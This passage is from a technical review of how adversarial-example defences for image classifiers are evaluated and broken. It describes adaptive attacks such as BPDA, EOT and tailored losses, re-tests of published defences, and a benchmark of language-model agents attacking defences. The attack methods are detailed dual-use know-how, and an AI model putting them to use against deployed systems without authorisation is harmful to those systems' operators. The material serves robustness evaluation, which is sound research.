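PGD's failure against Feature Scatter, also a published defence, is harder to detect. The unbounded attack succeeded on every image, and the black-box attack lowered accuracy by only half a point more than PGD, well within the sampling error. Yet accuracy under AutoAttack is 28.5 points lower than under PGD. The only visible sign is that doubling the bound lowered accuracy by just 6 points. Someone who checked only whether the larger bound made the attack more successful would have passed this defence, so the size of the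 change matters as well as its direction.

The results for the network trained with gradient clipping, which limits the gradients used to update its parameters, all followed the expected order. PGD beat the one-step and black-box attacks, and it was more successful with larger bounds. However, PGD still left the network with 11.5% accuracy, while AutoAttack reduced it to zero.

Gomes therefore adds a sixth sign, a large gap between a one-step attack and stronger ones. This sign would identify the network with gradient clipping, whose accuracy fell from 54% to zero. But one of Gomes's undefended networks also kept 43% accuracy under the one-step attack and none under PGD. Such a gap shows that the one-step attack is weak, but one-step attacks are also weak against many networks whose gradients work well.

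An evaluator who sees one of these signs should repair the attack, but can't infer from the sign how far accuracy will then fall. The attack may still be failing for the wrong reason even if none of the signs appears.

### Examining the search

Final accuracy leaves out most of what happened during an attack. The simplest way to examine the search itself is to plot the loss along the gradient's direction. In Gomes's plots, the loss of an undefended network climbed quickly and stayed high, while the loss of a soundly defended one climbed slowly. Where the gradients were misleading, the loss rose sharply close to the image and then fell again. A one-step attack jumps over this narrow peak and lands where the loss is low. Such a plot can reveal a bad direction, but it covers only one line through a 3,072-dimensional space, so a well-behaved plot still leaves almost all of the perturbation set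 unexamined.

In 2022, Pintor and colleagues published six indicators of failure that software can compute from the record of an attack. They include unavailable gradients, a loss that was still improving when the attack ran out of steps, and a run that passed through an adversarial example but returned a different image. The indicators help find errors in the attack's code and settings, but they are less useful when an attack runs smoothly but optimises the wrong objective, as AutoAttack did on the network with spare outputs.

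Zimmermann and colleagues published a test the same year that checks whether an attack can find adversarial examples that are known to exist. The evaluator keeps the defended network but replaces its last layer with a new two-class layer, trained so that every test image has an adversarial example within the bound. The evaluator then runs the original attack on this altered model. If the attack fails there, its failure on the real model is poor evidence of robustness. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Passing it is less conclusive, because adversarial examples in the real model may be harder to find than those in the altered one.

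Gradients or adversarial examples that make sense to people don't prove that a model is robust, though robust networks often have them and designers sometimes offer them as evidence. Suppose someone adds a unit to a robust CIFAR-10 network that stays at zero unless a faint checkerboard covers the image, in which case it overrides the network's answer. On ordinary photographs the unit is off, so the gradients are unchanged and just as easy to interpret. But an attacker can now fool the network on every image by adding a checkerboard with a strength of 8/255.

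The other checks could miss this unit too. A random change of the same size matches the checkerboard about 55 times less closely than an exact copy does, so random sampling would almost never switch the unit on. A black-box attack that relies on gradual improvement would get no signal from it, and a plot of the loss near the image would stay smooth.

### Networks of coupled oscillators

*Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024) introduced AKOrN, a defence whose evaluation does not settle whether it masks gradients. AKOrN replaces ordinary artificial neurons with small vectors of length 1 that rotate and pull one another into or out of alignment over several steps. Habibi and colleagues' oscillator network builds on this design. Miyato and colleagues trained AKOrN without adversarial examples and call it "robust by design". The convolutional version has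 88.91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 58.91% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a perturbation bound of 8/255 and gradients averaged over random draws.

Ordinary networks trained on clean images usually have zero accuracy under this attack. A conventional network trained on images with random noise kept 25.5% accuracy, while a version of AKOrN with about the same clean accuracy kept 64.9%. The oscillators therefore make a large difference, but they could be making the network robust or only making adversarial examples harder to find.

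Two further experiments make the question more pressing. In a version that combines convolution with attention, raising the dimension of each oscillator from 2 to 4 lowered robust accuracy from 51.56% to zero and raised clean accuracy by about two points. In the second experiment, the team removed a step that discards the part of each update pointing along the oscillator. The network rescales every oscillator to length 1 afterwards anyway, so this step affects only how far the oscillator turns, but removing it lowered robust accuracy from 64.9% to 0.1%.

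Real robustness could depend on such details, but so could gradient masking, since small changes to the dynamics can make gradients usable again. The two-dimensional oscillators fluctuate from one step to the next, which is a reason to check whether their gradients help an attack find adversarial examples. Miyato and colleagues report no black-box, transfer or unbounded attacks, which would help to distinguish real robustness from masking. They do show adversarial examples that people can interpret, but they made these with a bound of 64/255, eight times the bound in the robustness test. The examples show that gradients can produce a meaningful change at that larger bound. Smaller changes that mean nothing to people may still fool the model.

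Habibi and colleagues ran some of the missing tests. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested AKOrN on them. AKOrN kept 67.05% accuracy on these examples and 64.98% under the white-box attack, which is expected to be the stronger of the two.

Their own method, Oscillatory Predictive Learning, gave a different result. The network has 86.81% clean accuracy, and the table shows its accuracy under each attack, in per cent. PGD used five restarts and averaged gradients over five draws.

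| Attack | l-infinity, 8/255 | l-2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80 | 82.32 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10 | 82.11 |
| AutoAttack for randomised models | 76.63 (average of five networks) | not reported |
| Square Attack | 81.81 | not reported |
| Transfer from a ResNet-50 | 70.59 | 78.52 |

Habibi and colleagues point out that Square Attack was less successful than the gradient attacks, which is expected when gradients are informative. This is weak reassurance for a randomised model, because the randomness itself disrupts Square Attack, as it did on Boytsov and colleagues' three plain networks.

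The transfer attack's examples came from a different network, yet they fooled this one more often than PGD did with full access to it. This is the second of the five signs, and it appears under both bounds. Under the l-2 bound, ten times as many PGD steps lowered accuracy by only 0.21 points, while the transfer attack lowered it by another 3.6. More PGD steps would probably not have found those extra adversarial examples.

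Habibi and colleagues accept that the white-box figure is not a worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it. By their own measurements, the network's robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 70.59%, six points below the headline figure. The transfer attack fooled the network on about 16% of all images and the longest PGD run on about 11%. If these were entirely different images, robust accuracy would be only about 60%, even without a new attack.

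The improvement over AKOrN also shrinks when each network is scored on the attack that is more successful against it. Habibi and colleagues credit their pretraining with a gain of 11.65 points under AutoAttack, but scored this way the gain is 5.6 points (70.59% compared with 64.98%).

An easy next test would be to run the standard AutoAttack suite, including FAB and Square Attack, on a version of the network described in the paper's appendix. This version starts its oscillators from fixed states, so it makes no random choices that could interfere with the attacks. It scored 76.81% under the same protocol. The appendix also lists two networks with the same listed settings, one with 75.85% robust accuracy and the other with 30.13%. The second has higher clean accuracy. The five networks behind the headline figure vary by less than a point, so either the table omits a relevant setting or training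 sometimes produces a much weaker network.

### Filters trained to disagree

An attacker can average the gradients of a randomised defence only if the different draws broadly agree on which changes are harmful. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, set out to remove that agreement. They placed four small filters in front of a frozen ImageNet classifier, and the model chooses one at random for each prediction. Every filter makes a learned correction to the image. Training rewards correct answers on clean images and on adversarial examples made for the bare classifier, and it penalises agreement between the filters' gradients. The measure of agreement for filters i and j is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients,

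Γ = [ (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖) ]².

It is 1 for parallel gradients and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Guesmi and Shafique argue that this differs from gradient masking because every filter is differentiable and the gradients don't disappear. But a gradient can exist and still fail to lead to adversarial examples. Their theory shows only that a change designed for one filter is less likely to work on another when the agreement is low, and a white-box attacker can design the change for all four at once. If the four gradients are perpendicular and equally long, their average makes a 60-degree angle with each of them. The disagreement then slows the attack but doesn't stop it, because a small step along the average raises every filter's loss half as fast as an equal step along that filter's own gradient.

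They ran two checks to rule out misleading gradients. The first compared the computed gradient with the measured change in loss along ten random directions per image. The median difference was between 0.005 and 0.008, depending on the distance moved, and they took this as a sign that the gradients were informative. But the median length of the gradient was 1.67, and in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the slope along a random direction is typically only about 1/388 of that length, or 0.004. The error is as large as the slope being measured, and a gradient of zero for every pixel would have given a similar error. A real test would have measured the change in loss along the gradient's own direction, where the slope should be 1.67.

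The second check plotted the loss along two random directions. The plot was smooth and almost flat, with the loss varying by only about 0.00005. As Guesmi and Shafique define it, the plot extends at most about 0.017 from the image in Euclidean distance. The attack can change every pixel value by up to 4/255, so it can move about 6.1 from the image, more than 300 times as far. A smooth plot of such a small area can't rule out barriers farther away.

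Full knowledge of a defence should help an attacker. On one classifier, ResNet-v2, an existing attack called VMI, run by an attacker unaware of the filters, left 53.44% accuracy. PGD with averaged gradients, run by an attacker who knew about them, left 53.78%. Many of the percentages for this classifier are multiples of 1/189, which suggests a test on 189 images and a margin of error of about seven points. Even so, knowing about the filters gave PGD no visible advantage on this classifier, though it did help on the other three.

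The number of draws over which the attack averaged its gradients mattered most. The main adaptive tests used five draws per step. An appendix repeats the PGD test on a vision transformer with more draws, and accuracy at a perturbation bound of 4/255 fell from 57.62% with five draws to 44.39% with ten and 38.57% with twenty. With twenty draws, accuracy also fell from 76.14% at a bound of 1/255 to 18.47% at 8/255, so the averaged gradients do lead to adversarial examples.

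The number of draws matters because a small sample often misses one of the four filters. If each draw picks a filter with equal probability, five draws miss at least one filter in 77% of steps. Twenty draws do so in about 1% of steps, but they still give the filters unequal weight. A white-box attacker can instead compute the gradient through each filter once and average the results, which gives the exact average with less computation than five random draws.

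## Building an attack for one particular defence

When an attack fails for a reason other than the defence's robustness, the evaluator needs a better attack, and which attack is better depends on the defence. Papers that break defences usually leave out the failed attempts that came before the final attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) documents the whole process for thirteen published defences, all of which turned out to be weaker than claimed.

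Attackers usually work in the same order. They first read the paper and the code to find out which part of the defence stops existing attacks. They then choose a loss that rises only as the input gets closer to being misclassified, and make sure that an attack can follow its gradient. They run the attack, study how it fails, and revise it. Finally, they test the resulting images on the original defence, because the attack may have used a simplified version. Tramèr and colleagues often found understanding the code more useful than following the paper's explanation of why the defence should work.

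### Six themes from thirteen attacks

Tramèr and colleagues put simplicity first. Their attacks stay as close as possible to ordinary gradient steps on a suitable loss, and they add a component only when something simpler has failed. All of them are simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. When a simple attack fails, the attacker can usually find out why, whereas the failure of a complicated one has many possible causes. Six more specific themes recur:

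- Attack the whole defence, or something close to it. One defence compressed each image before classifying it, and its designers tested it with adversarial examples made for the bare classifier. Every step of the compression was differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues attacked the compression and the classifier together. They had to change a median of 14.8 pixels per image, about as many as an undefended model requires.
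- Find the parts that matter. A defence built on generative models combined three networks, four scores per class and a detector that rejected suspicious images. Only one of the four scores differed much between classes. An attack on that score alone brought the classifier's accuracy below 5%, and the detector caught few of the images.
- Choose an objective that makes the attack easier. To get past a detector, for example, an attacker can pick an ordinary image of another class and alter the input until the network's internal values match that image's. Any statistic that the detector computes from those values then looks normal too.
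- Use a consistent loss, which means one whose higher values always bring the attack closer to success.
- Try different ways of maximising the loss. The designers of one ensemble had run several similar gradient attacks with only ten small steps each. Tripling PGD's step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, using 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and three repeats lowered it to 7%. An attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original removed the rest.
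- If the defence includes adversarial training, train it against a strong attack on that defence. ME-Net randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image from those that remain. An adversarially trained version kept 32% accuracy, while the same network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%. The attack used in training had not accounted for the random deletions, so it probably gave the network only weak examples to learn from.

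### Losses that reward the wrong change

The fourth theme is easy to violate. One of the thirteen defences has a separate detector for each class and predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers attacked it by maximising a loss equal to the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for ship, so the loss is 3. If the attack raises all three scores by 4, the loss rises to 7, but cat still leads by 2. An attack could therefore reach the greatest possible loss without changing the prediction.

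Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class t and maximised

h_t(x′) − max over i ≠ t of h_i(x′),

where h_i(x′) is the score of the detector for class i on the altered image. With dog as the target, this loss is −2 both before and after the change that raised every score by 4, so the attack gains nothing from such changes. It becomes positive exactly when dog takes the lead. At that point the attack switches to raising the dog score alone, because the defence also rejects images on which every score is low. Running this attack for each wrong class and keeping the best result lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. AutoAttack made a similar mistake on the network with spare outputs.

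A consistent loss can still be hard to optimise. Another defence assigns each class a fixed target point and predicts the class whose point is nearest to the network's internal description of the image. Its designers tested it with gradient attacks on the cross-entropy loss, using negative squared distances as logits. The highest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, and a gap that large makes cross-entropy gradients tiny or rounds them to zero. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. When Tramèr and colleagues instead minimised the distance to each wrong class's target point, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

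A loss with several terms is also harder to optimise, because improving one term may make another worse. One detector rejects an image if random noise changes the model's output too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the prediction. Its designers tried to get past both tests with a four-term loss, but two of the terms had no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues instead used ordinary PGD to make an image that the model misclassified with high confidence. They then ran a binary search along the line between that image and the original to find a point that passed both tests. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced accuracy to zero, and the detector caught none of the images.

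### Replacing a gradient of zero

Some defences contain a step without a useful slope. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value, on the scale of 0 to 255, to the nearest multiple of 16:

r(t) = 16 × round(t / 16).

The slope of the loss with respect to the pixel value t is its slope with respect to r(t) multiplied by r′(t). Between jumps, r(t) is flat, so r′(t) is 0, which makes the gradient that PGD uses 0 too.

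Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real rounding step in the forward pass but uses a substitute slope when computing the gradient. Rounding never moves a value by more than 8, so r(t) rises about as fast as t over longer distances, and the natural substitute for r′(t) is 1.

Suppose the defence rounds a pixel value of 100 to 96, and the classifier's loss rises when it receives a higher value there. With BPDA and a step size of 2, PGD moves the value to 102, 104 and then 106. After the first step, the classifier still receives 96. But 106 rounds to 112, so a change of 6 in the image raises the classifier's input by 16, and the rounding makes the attack stronger for this pixel value.

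The attacker has to keep the real step in the forward pass. Without rounding, the model's output would change as soon as the value reached 102, so an attack might stop there even though the real classifier would still receive 96. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes was either completely ineffective or many times less effective. BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because its gradients are only approximate.

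The substitute can be any function that stays close to the real component and has a slope the attack can follow. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones followed by zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit's sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual rise. On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 0.031, the attack lowered accuracy from 50% to zero.

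An attack can also fail because its substitute poorly approximates the function it replaces. ME-Net's designers treated its deletion and reconstruction of pixels as if it returned the original image, but Tramèr and colleagues found that one of its reconstruction methods didn't come close to doing so on CIFAR-10. A more exact substitute did not improve the attack in that case. Tramèr and colleagues advise trying a simpler loss first and using BPDA only as a last resort, on functions that are already almost differentiable.

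### Averaging over a defence's randomness

For a defence that makes random choices, the attacker wants to raise the average loss over those choices. Let L_r(x) be the loss on image x when the random choices come out as r. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E_r[ L_r(x) ] = E_r[ ∇ₓ L_r(x) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ L_rᵢ(x), with the sum over i = 1, …, n.

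Here rᵢ is the ith of n fresh draws, and the attacker repeats the averaging at every step. The random error in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many draws and four times the computation. With ten draws, Athalye and colleagues broke a network that randomly switches off some of its units. On ME-Net, Tramèr and colleagues reproduced an accuracy of 35% with BPDA alone and lowered it to 15% by averaging over 40 draws.

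The stage at which an attack averages also matters. Mixup Inference blends the input with several randomly chosen images and averages the model's outputs on the blends. Its designers ran several separate attacks and averaged the resulting adversarial images, which left an adversarially trained network with about 57% accuracy. But each of those attacks had followed unreliable gradients throughout, and averaging failed attacks seldom produces a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients within each step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the network's 42.5% without Mixup Inference.

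An attacker can also use randomness against a defence that has none. The output of k-winners-take-all jumps too often for single gradients to help. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by adding random noise to 20,000 copies of the image at every step and averaging over them. This lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16%.

Averaging gradients over random noise (EOT) doesn't fix an unsuitable loss. One detector looks for images whose logits shift unusually far under random noise. PGD with EOT finds images that withstand the noise, but it also makes the model abnormally confident, which the detector flags. Tramèr and colleagues instead minimised the distance between the altered image's logits and those of an ordinary image from another class, still averaging over the noise, and the attack succeeded every time.

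### Changing the search or the model

Some defences clean each image by running an optimisation loop, and the gradient through all the repetitions vanishes or explodes. Reparameterisation avoids the loop. If g is the cleaning step and f is the classifier, the attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the cleaner leaves alone, so that

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z.

The attacker then writes the altered image as x′ = h(z) and searches over z. For such images, f(g(x′)) equals f(h(z)), so the gradient no longer has to pass through g. If the cleaner replaces each input with the closest picture that an image generator can produce, the generator can serve as h, because the cleaner leaves the generator's own pictures unchanged. The attacker must still keep h(z) inside the perturbation set around the original image.

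The equation may not hold for a real cleaner. Athalye and colleagues used this method on Defense-GAN, a defence for handwritten digits that works in this way, and found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures. A perfect cleaner would have left these pictures unchanged, but the real one altered them because its search is imperfect. The team had to use BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45% of the images.

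A more drastic approach is to remove the component that makes the defence hard to attack, run a standard attack on the simplified copy, and test the resulting inputs on the real defence. Unlike BPDA, which runs the real component at every step, this method does not use the real defence while searching for adversarial inputs. It works only if the copy is nearly identical to the original. Attacks transferred between separately trained networks are much weaker, even when the networks share an architecture. Tramèr and colleagues note that the best of these attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so 60% accuracy under transfer attacks is weak evidence of robustness.

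One of the thirteen defences, an ensemble, applied exponentials and logarithms to its outputs. These operations cancel mathematically but lose precision in a computer. Tramèr and colleagues removed them and switched to a loss based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. Accuracy under attack fell from a reported 57% to under 20%. Targeting each wrong class separately, from five random starts, reduced it to below 5%.

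### A worked case: Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presented a defence that seemed robust, accurate and efficient. Without adversarial training, it kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at a bound of 8/255, comparable with the three best models on RobustBench at the time. On CIFAR-100 it kept about 48%, roughly 5 points more than the best competitor. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above 90%, and it needed only one pass through an ordinary convolutional network per image.

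The defence has three parts. The first shows the network several versions of the image at once. It shrinks a CIFAR-10 image from 32 pixels a side to 16, 8 and 4, enlarges each one back to 32, and stacks them with the full-sized one, so the network receives 12 colour channels instead of 3. Each version gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. The noise has a strength of 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, about three times the attacker's bound. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small, constant movements of the human eye.

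The second part takes predictions from several layers of the network, each through its own small linear classifier. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack changes the final layer's prediction from "dog" to "car", most earlier layers still predict "dog".

CrossMax, the third part, combines these predictions so that one badly fooled layer can't determine the result. The idea comes from auctions in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, which removes the incentive to exaggerate. In this invented example, a picture of a cat has fooled one of three layers.

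| Logits | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer 3, fooled | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Mean | 2.3 | 8 | 0.7 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −2 |

An ordinary average gives "dog", because the third layer's 20 outweighs everything else. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all the logits in that layer. The rows become (0, −2, −4), (0, −1, −2) and (−20, 0, −19). It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores, which here changes only the ship column, to −2, 0 and −17. Last, it takes the kth highest score for each class. The released code uses the third highest across its larger set of layers. This example uses the middle of the three scores, which makes "cat" the highest-scoring class.

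The same rule also reduces the gradient information available to an attacker. In the example, slightly increasing the first layer's dog logit changes none of the final scores, so the gradient with respect to that logit is zero. If the rule used an average instead of the middle score, every logit would have a nonzero gradient. The layer that supplies the middle score can also change during the attack, which changes the gradient abruptly.

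### Taking the defence apart

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had some evidence against gradient masking. Attacks on their model changed images in ways that people could interpret, and an unlimited attack starting from a blank picture produced recognisable features of the target class. They proposed that models with this property will also be robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked the original evaluation. When they planted adversarial examples in a modified model, following Zimmermann and colleagues' test, the original attack found them for only 60% of the images. They also plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother but left a marked local minimum, so both the randomness and the way the defence combined its layers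 may have been hindering the attack.

The team trained the defence using the code its designers released, then attacked it on 100 test images. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. Each attack from PGD to tuning adds to the one in the row before it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
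| Transfer from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Further tuning | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this attack and a separate APGD attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Ordinary PGD already beat AutoAttack, probably because the random errors had more chance to cancel over 500 steps. The largest single drop in accuracy came from bypassing CrossMax. Zhang and colleagues made a copy of the model that averages its layers' predictions instead of using CrossMax, and found the copy much easier to attack. This could mean either that CrossMax made the model more robust or that it hid the gradients. To find out which, they tested the copy's adversarial examples on the real defence. If CrossMax had made the model robust, the defence should have resisted them, but its accuracy fell by 21 points.

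Averaging the gradients over random draws lowered the defence's accuracy under attack by another 5 points. The tuned attack used more steps, up to 100 draws per step, and a loss based on the gap between logits instead of cross-entropy. In a small comparison on 32 images, using too few draws made the attack much weaker, while using more than 100 did not consistently improve it.

The separate attack used APGD on the same copy. It first allowed changes of up to three times the permitted size, which makes promising directions easier to find, then reduced the limit to the permitted 8/255 for the last 40% of the steps. Used alone, it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.8%. Zhang and colleagues also attacked the images that the model had misclassified before any attack, because a randomised model may classify them correctly the next time.

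The re-test used only 100 images, so its 11% result has a sampling error of about six points either way, which is far too small to explain the gap from the claimed 62%. The re-test covers the version that the released code produces. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reached their higher figures with larger models and longer training, and some with light adversarial training too, but they did not release those models. An accuracy of about 11% under attack is still more than an ordinary network keeps. The defence's gradients were interpretable, so it is a counterexample to the idea that interpretable attacks imply high robustness.

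### A bug in the attack

The first version of this re-test was wrong. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its change from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image. With a limit of 8, a pixel value of 100 could move to 108 in the first stage, 116 in the second and 180 in the tenth, so the final images could differ from the originals by ten times the permitted amount. Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the mistake.

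Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack and added the results of an independent re-test by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. They now check their work with two separate programs. The first runs the attack and saves the finished images. The second loads those images, the original test pictures and the unmodified defence, and measures the accuracy. Because the second program shares nothing with the attack, it can catch an image that exceeds the bound or that fools only the simplified copy of the defence. A reader can ask for the same files when someone claims to have broken a defence.

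### Can software do this work?

Zhang and colleagues needed no new technique. They think breaking a defence now mainly requires applying known methods rigorously until one works. Tramèr and colleagues had written in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They argued that no fixed procedure can be enough, because someone can build a defence that stops any given attack without being robust. AutoAttack had by then been tested on four of the thirteen defences they attacked, and on two of those it succeeded only partially, while their own attacks succeeded completely.

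Language-model agents read code, write programs and run experiments rather than follow a fixed procedure. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents can break image defences by themselves. The team searched 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 sufficiently different defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, even after hours of manual repair, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. The team added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which are real defences rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

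An agent can receive the paper, the code, a working version of the model, a perturbation bound and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that stay within the bound. To summarise the results in a single figure, Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy. This rule is easy to check, but it makes a score of 100% unlikely. An adversarially trained network with 85% clean accuracy and a true robust accuracy of 50% would count as unbroken however good the agent was. An attack that cut robust accuracy from a claimed 80% to 50% wouldn't count as a success either.

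| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The first two attackers did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences. Exercises are therefore a poor guide to how useful an agent is for testing real defences.

In an early version of the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four steps: run the defence on an image, make it differentiable, carry out a one-step attack, and extend that to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Many failures came from converting untidy research code, before any adversarial reasoning was necessary. Others came from misunderstanding what a gradient is for, as when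 the agent gave a non-differentiable operation a custom gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. When a defence had misleading gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

Memorisation probably explains little of the result. Some of the defences already had published attacks that a model might have memorised, but giving the agent the attack paper barely improved its success rate.

These scores date from 2025, and language models have become much better at programming and research since then. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the benchmark's public record of attempts, lists no attacker newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so today's agents would probably score at least 37%. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed new attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

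Anyone judging a defence can already use agents cheaply, since the early runs cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees per defence. A separate program can confirm any adversarial examples an agent finds, but an agent may fail for reasons unrelated to the defence's robustness. None of the early agents broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, an outdated version of a programming library, and they spent most of their attempts calling functions that version doesn't contain.

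## What happened when published defences were tested again

One broken defence is weak evidence about whether others will fail. Four larger studies, published between 2017 and 2022, re-tested 41 defences in total and give a better idea of how often reported robustness holds up.

In the first study, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors, which try to recognise and reject adversarial examples instead of labelling them correctly. Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen in 2020. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defences that run an iterative computation on each image before classifying it, usually to alter the image or adjust the network.

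| Year | Defences re-tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The ten detectors in the first seven papers on detection | Tailored attacks got past all ten |
| 2018 | All nine defences at the ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate | Seven masked gradients; six of these failed completely and one partly |
| 2020 | Thirteen from three leading conferences, chosen to illustrate different ideas | All thirteen were less robust than claimed |
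| 2022 | Nine test-time defences, described as a representative variety | All nine were less robust than reported |

### Claimed and re-tested accuracy

The next table compares claimed and re-tested accuracy under attack, in per cent, for ten cases. The results are for CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity bound of about 8/255, except for random resizing (ImageNet) and ensemble diversity (a bound of 0.01). The last column shows how many percentage points of robust accuracy the defence added to the network it was meant to protect.

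| Defence | Re-test | Claimed | Re-tested | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 2018 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80 | 30 | −17 |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8 | 0 | 0 |
| K-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0 | 0.16 | about −40 |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57 | under 5 | under 5 |
| Ensemble diversity | 2020 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
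| Mixup Inference with adversarial training | 2020 | 57 | 43.9 | 1.4 |
| Label-consistency purification | 2022 | 51.02 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Score-based purification | 2022 | 69.71 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| SODEF with adversarial training | 2022 | 57.76 | 52.2 | −1.7 |

Most of these claims were wrong by a wide margin, but some of the defended models were still partly robust. The network with Mixup Inference is fairly robust, although nearly all of its robustness comes from adversarial training. Score-based purification raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from zero to 33.7%, but that figure may still be too high because the attack took only ten steps.

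The negative numbers are more surprising, because they mean that adding a second defence to adversarial training made the network less robust. With thermometer encoding, the network kept 30% accuracy against a stronger attack than the one used in training, compared with 47% for adversarial training without the encoding. The attack used in training was too weak, as it was for ME-Net.

Croce and colleagues found smaller losses of this kind in four of their nine cases, where the defences lowered the accuracy of already robust networks by between 1.0 and 5.5 points. One of the four was SODEF, which passes an image's features through a layer that simulates a differential equation. The smallest of these losses may not occur with other networks, since one defence lowered one network's accuracy by 2.0 points but changed that of two others by at most 0.2 points. The extra computation is easier to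 establish, as the nine defences took between 2 and 518 times as long per prediction as the networks they protected.

Another of the nine defences could not have worked in principle. It alters each image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already assigns. The label almost never changes, so an adversarial example that fools the original classifier still fools the defended one. Its designers reported 79.2% robust accuracy. An attack that uses only the predicted labels reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defence. Adversarial examples made on the undefended classifier lowered both figures to 63.7%.

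### Why the original tests missed these failures

Many early detectors had been tested only against weak attacks. One, which used a small network to inspect the classifier's internal values, caught 99% of the adversarial examples from two simple methods. Carlini and Wagner tried a stronger attack that wasn't designed to evade the detector. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of the resulting images, but it also rejected 28% of ordinary ones. Six of the ten detectors they tested were much less effective than believed against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use.

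Other detectors relied on a quirk of the dataset. One looked for unusual patterns in the statistical components of an image that normally vary least. This worked on MNIST because the pixels around the edge of a handwritten digit are nearly always zero and ordinary attacks change them slightly, but an attacker can avoid detection by leaving those pixels unchanged. CIFAR-10 pictures have no such empty border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images on that dataset. Another detector rejected an image if the network's internal values for it looked unlikely for the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial version of a picture looked more likely than the original 80% of the time.

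By 2018, designers of defences more often considered stronger attacks, but some dismissed them as impractical. The designers of random resizing tested it against an attack that covered a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and wrote that covering many more would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over random patterns (EOT) and reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

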